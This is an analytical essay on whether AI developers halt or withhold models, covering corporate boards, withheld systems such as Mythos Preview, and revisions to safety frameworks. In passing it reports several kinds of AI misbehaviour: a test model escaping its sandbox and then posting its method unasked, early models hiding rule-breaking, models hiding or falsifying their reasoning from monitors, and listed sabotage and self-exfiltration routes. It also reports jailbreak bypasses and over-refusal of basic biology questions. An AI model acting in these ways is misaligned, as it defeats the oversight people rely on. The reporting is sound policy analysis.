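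One set of 91 cases comes from a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. In each case, an organisation suspended, withdrew or cancelled an AI system and did not later bring it back. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of these decisions. But in 77 of the 91, the system was already in use when the organisation gave it up, often after a public outcry.

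The other set came from a survey of 28 people who work on AI systems. They described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of these 17 cases, technical problems in 14 and lack of resources in nine. Most respondents said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

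| | Incident database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 17 |
| Ethical concerns contributed | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Typical stage | After deployment | Before deployment |

The two sources differ so much partly because people report systems to an incident database when they think those systems have done harm. The survey gives a better idea of decisions the public never hears about, but it is very small, and its respondents volunteered. They described projects such as fraud detection and notification summaries, so a developer might take ethical concerns more seriously if a system could kill millions of people.

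An organisation's stated reason for withdrawing a system can be misleading. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that cost may influence organisations more than ethics does, and that raising the expected cost of lawsuits could make them more willing to drop harmful systems. But frontier developers have plenty of money and very capable engineers, so the most common reasons in the survey are unlikely to stop them.

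Organisations also tend to revive systems they have abandoned. Many of the survey respondents expected their organisations to try again when they had more time or staff. In the incident database, Chappidi and Singh found organisations that had suspended a system in one city but continued it in another, or had relaunched a system after removing a single feature.

### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

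On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

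When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman, they found that the staff, who accounted for almost all of the company's value, could leave within a week. An independent review concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about AI safety. But a board that ordered a halt for safety reasons would also need the cooperation of staff and investors.

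Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring to that crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept a 26% stake and the power to appoint and remove every director. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair may observe the commercial board's meetings but may not be a member of that board.

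The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring quoted by Audacy, had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that objection, but it does not reveal how long the delays were or what caused them, and delaying a model costs a company much less than cancelling it.

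Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more. The committee's members are part-time directors with no dedicated staff that outsiders know of, and nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the commercial one, though in September 2026 the nonprofit added a second director without a commercial seat, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The committee also depends on what the company's own experts find. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, saying that the team remains.

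In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation. The committee can intervene, but OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee's approval right would let it end a training run or stop internal use, where much of the danger lies. Investors cannot vote to remove the committee, but they can refuse to invest more, and staff can still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

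### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust has up to five members, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale.

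These arrangements do more to protect Anthropic's managers from investors than to give the trust control over those managers. In October 2026 one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the chief executive broke ties under the rules in force before the listing. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a further check on the trust. For one particular seat among the trust's four, a board committee can refuse the trust's nominee, or its removal of the director without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of the company's employees. Employees who own shares would then help choose who oversees decisions that could make those shares worth less.

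The trust is publicly known to have used its power only to make appointments, such as that of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. It is unclear whether the trust could stop a particular model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust could replace enough directors to change the chief executive, but that would be slow, and a model's weights could leak in the meantime.

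AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned earlier that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. That is now harder, because several parties must agree to change the structure. Public investors cannot vote the founders out, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors from lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. However, investors can still sell their shares, and staff can leave for a rival. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

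If Anthropic's founders wanted a halt, they could probably withstand shareholders' anger, provided that enough staff stayed and the money lasted. If they did not want one, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to impose it on founders who run the company every day and have the loyalty of most employees. OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, a founder in a similar position, in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

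### Bodies that can say no

Some organisations do have to obey an order to stop. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and later that month it barred Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX, which stayed capped at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. Boeing's shareholders and staff could do little about this, because an airline cannot legally fly a grounded aircraft. No airline could gain a lead by ignoring the order, since it applied to all of them.

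The same regulator had done much worse a few years earlier. It had let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and it kept the aircraft flying after a crash in October 2018. It grounded the MAX only after a second crash in March 2019, and after China and several other countries had done so. The two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator's legal power to stop something is of little use if the regulator relies on the company's own judgement of the danger.

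Under US federal rules, university officials cannot approve a medical study that an ethics board has rejected, though they can block one it has approved. Every board must have at least one member from outside the institution, and members may not vote on studies in which they have a conflict of interest. The government can enforce these rules by suspending research it funds. In 2001, seven weeks after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. Johns Hopkins received more federal research money than any other university and had to comply.

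Members of an organisation can also have effective power to halt its work. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which have very few accidents for such dangerous work. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who sees a danger can suspend flights without asking a superior first. The navy does not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong and often praises one who was right. This works partly because a mistaken halt delays flights by only a few minutes. A mistaken halt at a frontier developer could delay work by months and cost billions of dollars, and the company seems unlikely to praise the engineer who called it.

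In each of these cases, the person who says no does not lose by refusing. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers who said no worked for managers who could overrule them, and their company depended on a customer that wanted to launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is between the two, since it can block a release but answers to a board most of whose members also oversee the business.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make this documentation as rigorous as its equivalents in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would still put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to stop.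 This change would matter only if someone other than the chief executive could reject the documentation without being overruled.

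## AI models that were finished and withheld

If a chief executive already wants to withhold a model, nobody has to overrule them. Since 2011, AI developers have several times withheld a finished system without an order from any regulator. Five of these cases are well enough known to compare.

### From face recognition to the first Claude

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference that the company had built face recognition technology and withheld it. The product would have let users identify strangers from photographs. Schmidt said people could use it very badly as well as very well. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built, looked at and decided to stop, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, which expresses little trust in him. Earlier that month he had given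 a more self-interested reason, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011): popularising face recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences.

SC Media reported that in December 2018 Google promised not to offer general-purpose face recognition to other companies until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Google stuck to that decision, but strangers became identifiable anyway. By January 2020 a start-up, Clearview AI, said it had gathered billions of images of faces from websites including YouTube, which Google owns, and American police were secretly using its app to identify people. Google did not respond with a rival product, and SC Media reported that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, supported a temporary ban on face recognition in public places. Google could do without the product it gave up, and it still used a milder form of the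 technology, which sorts the pictures in a user's own collection by face.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019, but at first released only the smallest of its four versions. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying it was worried about misuse of the larger ones and would use what it learned from the smaller ones to decide what to do next. It released the largest version in November, after studying the model with partners for nine months. Readers found text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale), which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

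OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. That was a reasonable aim, but it means the timetable probably influenced the outcome as much as the findings did.

Google had capable chatbots for almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 but declined to release even a research demonstration because of concerns about safety and bias. It announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in 2021, and let small groups of outsiders try a limited version in August 2022. Two of the main designers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left by then, frustrated that Google would not release their work. Their new company, Character.AI, opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months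 before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders told staff that a company of Google's size risked more reputational damage from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Google still opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, to the public in March 2023.

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it, partly because he feared starting a race to build more dangerous systems, and the company kept testing the model's safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. NDTV dates Claude's release to March 2023, the same month as Bard's. Perrigo estimates in *Inside Anthropic* that withholding Claude probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

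Amodei was waiting to avoid starting a race, so another developer could easily remove his reason by starting one. A developer that fears misuse can keep withholding a model even after a rival releases something similar, since its own release might still add to the harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld a model more deliberately in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its ability to hack. The company's safety framework did not require this, as a footnote in the system card states, so management could have chosen to release the model instead.

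Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic thus gave Google, one of its main competitors, access to a model it considered too dangerous for the public. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic monitored whether participants kept to the permitted defensive work but did not block suspicious requests, because an attacker and someone testing defences can send the same request. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

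By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced an extension of access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Defenders therefore had limited time to get ahead, and checking, reporting and repairing flaws now held them up more than finding them.

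In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as now strong enough. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. They pass such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off the safeguards altogether, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

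Anthropic can hardly have invented and tested these safeguards in a week, and it later said that testing had taken place over the preceding weeks. It most likely lowered its requirements for precision. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but on 9 June it admitted that its safeguards would block many harmless requests and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

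Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but nine weeks after withholding it in April, the company gave the public a restricted form of the same level of capability. Anthropic's own staff had begun using an early version fifteen weeks before that release. The unrestricted form is still limited to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out the current terms, under which security teams and biologists can apply for access at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price. Approving users one group at a time has so far lasted eight months, much longer than the nine-week ban on all public use.

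### Three days on sale

The US government stopped the release almost at once. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model without the hacking safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and did so that night.

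Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called this a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some users then complained that it refused basic questions about biology.

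Anthropic obeyed the government's order within hours, although it believed the order was mistaken. Its own decision in April had been easier to reverse, since the company could do so whenever it judged its safeguards good enough. But the episode is a poor model of how an outside body should decide, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. A regulator with the power to halt products within hours also needs a reliable way to choose which ones.

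### Was the danger real?

Critics have accused developers of withholding models for publicity. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell also implies that it has the best model, and outsiders cannot check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the report on Mythos Preview "smells overhyped" and wanted to know how much help people had given the model. GPT-2 had already prompted the same suspicion. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had himself released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intentions but doubted "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them.

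*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides independent evidence about Mythos Preview. It distinguishes two skills that an attacker needs, which are finding a software flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already being sold to the public, was about three months ahead. Commentators who had thought the two models roughly equal were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

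The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, recorded flaws rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of that rise could have come from Anthropic and others suddenly spending money on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

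Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found that the model was better at cyberattacks than earlier models. The version given to partners completed one simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But the simulated networks lacked many of the defences that a careful organisation has, and Quinn notes that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

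Wiblin put the chance of exaggeration at 50% in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, while Willison, an independent software developer, found the risks credible and thought extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off. On the evidence, the danger was real, though Anthropic's announcement probably overstated how much better the model was at finding flaws. Anthropic may still have had a marketing motive, because a true warning can also sell a product. That motive is least plausible for Claude in 2022. Anthropic did not publicise its decision to withhold the model at the time and lost a great deal of business, though the story later helped its reputation for caution.

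Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts GPT-2 with Mythos Preview. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it did not know what effects the model might have, whereas Mythos Preview posed a specific danger through its exploits for most of the world's software. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and people now tend to cite it as a false alarm. But a developer that withholds models whenever the danger is uncertain should expect to be wrong fairly often, and in GPT-2's case the result was a nine-month wait for a model that few people needed.

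### Staff who doubt their own models

By late 2026 the developers had much stronger models that they had not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed these models could be released safely. The report is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, some of whom work outside the companies. The companies have thousands of staff, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so the report establishes that the debate is happening but not how many employees are on each side.

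The sources worry mainly about control. Training by reward makes models more capable and also better at cheating to get the reward. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

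Some of the people Mills describes think researchers can fix these problems. Others want the companies to stop training new models. A middle position is that companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. In one version of this proposal, outsiders would benefit from the models through products for business, science or mathematics. The developer could then earn money from a model it had judged too dangerous to release, and would have less reason to stop training even more powerful ones.

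OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, though releases are not the sources' only worry. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", rejecting a defence that the company's own decision in April might have seemed to offer. The spokesperson said that Anthropic's responsibility began in training, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed one recent training run to improve security.

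### What ended the restraint

| System | Stated reason | Time withheld | What ended it | Developer's use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face recognition | Misuse; risk of broad laws | At least 2011 to 2020 | Nothing in that period | Sorting users' own photos |
| GPT-2 | Misuse | 9 months | A planned schedule and little sign of misuse | Research with partners |
| Google's chatbots | Safety, bias, reputation | About 3 years | ChatGPT | Research and small trials |
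| Claude (2022) | Fear of starting a race | About 7 months | Probably ChatGPT | Safety testing |
| Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | 9 weeks, until a similar model | New safeguards | Heavy use in research and coding |

In each of these cases except perhaps Mythos Preview, another company released something comparable or stronger while the developer was still waiting. Whether the developer then released its own model seems to have depended on how much it stood to lose by holding back. Google makes most of its money from advertising and could leave face recognition to Clearview. It could not leave chatbots to others, because they threatened its search engine. Anthropic had little to sell besides its chatbot. Both companies released their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT.

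In the case of Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped holding back before a rival forced it to. If its own estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lead was right, it did so well before rivals would have caught up. Anthropic did not cite competition as a reason in its announcements, but a company with a strong model and safeguards that nearly work can lose customers by waiting, even if no rival has caught up.

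Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a random sample, because outsiders know only about cases that the companies or their staff chose to disclose. Developers may have abandoned other systems they considered too dangerous without saying so, though after 2022 a company would probably not have kept quiet for long about a decision that made it look responsible. None of the language models on the list was withheld from the public for more than about three years, and the longest delay ended once a competitor showed how much people wanted the product.

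### What withholding leaves in place

People can still gain unauthorised access to a model that is withheld from the public. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They used it regularly for the next two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they showed screenshots and a live demonstration as proof and that, according to the source, they did not use it for hacking. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off access. But if curious amateurs could get in on the first day, a state intelligence service could presumably do more. Each partner that receives a model is also another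 place where someone might get in, and Project Glasswing had about 200 partners by June.

A model kept entirely inside the company, with no partners using it, could still cause accidents. In one test, a researcher instructed an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. It escaped, reached the open internet by a route its designers had not intended, and sent the message. Then, without being told to, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Early versions also broke a rule and tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. A developer that runs millions of internal tasks should expect to see even behaviour this rare repeatedly. Mills adds that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

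Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists six ways in which Mythos Preview could do serious harm if it pursued aims of its own. It could deliberately do all its safety research badly, sabotage particular projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the data used to train later models, copy itself out of the company, or run secretly on the company's machines. All six could happen without a public release. Staff were already using the model for coding, producing data and training other models, sometimes with little supervision, so it had the opportunity to take most of the necessary steps. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for any earlier model. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

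A withheld model can also speed up work on its successor. Anthropic argued in April that this effect was modest. Staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, but the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the speed this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own, and found that most of the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. The estimate is the developer's own and concerns a model from early 2026. Since then, as Mills notes, a mathematician at Anthropic has used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Models of that strength could help AI research considerably more, which would give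 a company that withholds them an advantage over its competitors.

Internal use also reduces outside scrutiny. The Amazon researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 within three days of its release, after thousands of hours of testing had missed it or judged it unimportant. Outsiders can't test a withheld model this way unless the company gives them access. The public also has to trust the company not to misuse the model. Zvi points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits that Mythos Preview found.

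However, a developer can monitor its own staff more closely than millions of customers, and can withdraw a model from staff without breaking a contract. If the main danger is the model itself, though, the developer would also have to restrict its own researchers. The government order of 12 June did this to a small extent, because it applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic imposed no comparable limit when it withheld Mythos Preview in April.

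## Written promises to stop, and how they changed

Anthropic was free to release Mythos Preview. A written promise limits that kind of freedom, because the company decides before it has a valuable product to lose, and outsiders can later compare its actions with what it wrote. AI developers have published such promises since 2018. They have also published their revisions, so anyone can check which parts lasted.

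### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It would settle the terms case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

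This is a promise to drop out of the race, in Carlsmith's sense, and then to help the winner. Few companies in any industry have offered as much. But OpenAI named nobody outside the company to judge whether a rival was close enough or careful enough, so its own executives would have to conclude that a competitor was ahead of them and trustworthy. The Babcock experiment suggests that people find it hard to reach conclusions that cost them money.

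OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, but it has cited the clause as reassurance. In an essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI described it as part of a structure that it said aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. The same passage mentioned a cap on investors' returns, which the 2025 restructuring abolished. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. But OpenAI left the charter on its website with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound.

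### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are more technical and turn if-then commitments into detailed rules. For each dangerous capability, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, the developer sets out tests and safeguards. Some safeguards limit what users can get the model to do, and others protect its weights from theft. If the safeguards were not ready, the early frameworks required the developer to withhold the model or, at higher levels of danger, to stop training.

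The first difficulty is that a model's failure on a test does not prove it lacks the capability, because a better prompt or a little more training might bring it out. Developers therefore try to issue a warning while the model is still some distance below the threshold, but nobody knows how to measure that distance well.

The developer also assesses its own work. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The same two people propose changes to the policy, so they are well placed to amend a promise they find inconvenient, although the board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

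### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic has issued eight revisions since, all listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

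| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause training if safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise; fewer fixed tests; six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
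| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; regular public risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still pause if it chooses |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

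Some of the original rules had worked badly. Anthropic reviewed its first year under them and reported four lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show that a model could grow sixfold before reaching the threshold, which was the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic responded by allowing more time between assessments and dropping the fixed margin, which it said nobody could yet estimate with confidence.

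The change of May 2025 is harder to see as tidying up, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. The standard was written for the next level of danger, and the only insiders it had excluded from the attackers it covered were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's reason, which may well be right, was that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to follow from a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees.

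On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the model was not pursuing harmful aims of its own, but would not by itself have required a pause. Anthropic was already writing similar reports. The higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, had stricter requirements. Two weeks later Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the promise to pause.

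The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Under the recommendations for the highest threshold, a developer would have to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that thieves backed by a leading state could not steal them. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

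Anthropic's remaining promise to wait is in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. But if one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but need not delay.

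The first promise is to use a lead over competitors to slow down, and the second is a form of collective restraint without a treaty. Neither covers the situation Anthropic fears most, a close race against at least one careless rival. Frontier developers are usually only a few months apart and see little of each other's safety work, so Anthropic will rarely have the evidence that either promise requires. The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to the company's discretion, as it was with Mythos Preview.

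### A threshold reached

Anthropic has since applied the new rules. The threshold for automated AI research is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. At a doubled rate, one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithms together would normally give a ninefold gain in a year, they would instead give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

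In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second condition. The threshold would no longer be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stayed constant or fell because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved difficult to define.

The definition mattered because the measurements were very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July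 models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it had revised its prospectus over the preceding fortnight, first warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and then adding that this had already happened. Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

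Anthropic has not had to stop anything as a result. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended, and an "eyes on everything" system in which AI searches records of all critical development work for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic must also publish risk reports and submit them to at least one outside reviewer. These duties are substantial, but the 2025 versions of the policy required safeguards at a similar threshold, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without them.

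In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that AI which improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it needs the capability it once promised to hold off on until it had the right protections.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated the risk from its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

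OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scheme in April and promised stronger requirements for showing that safeguards worked. A model with high capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with critical capability needed them during development as well. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate at the critical level. In this respect the second version was about as strict as the first, and clearer.

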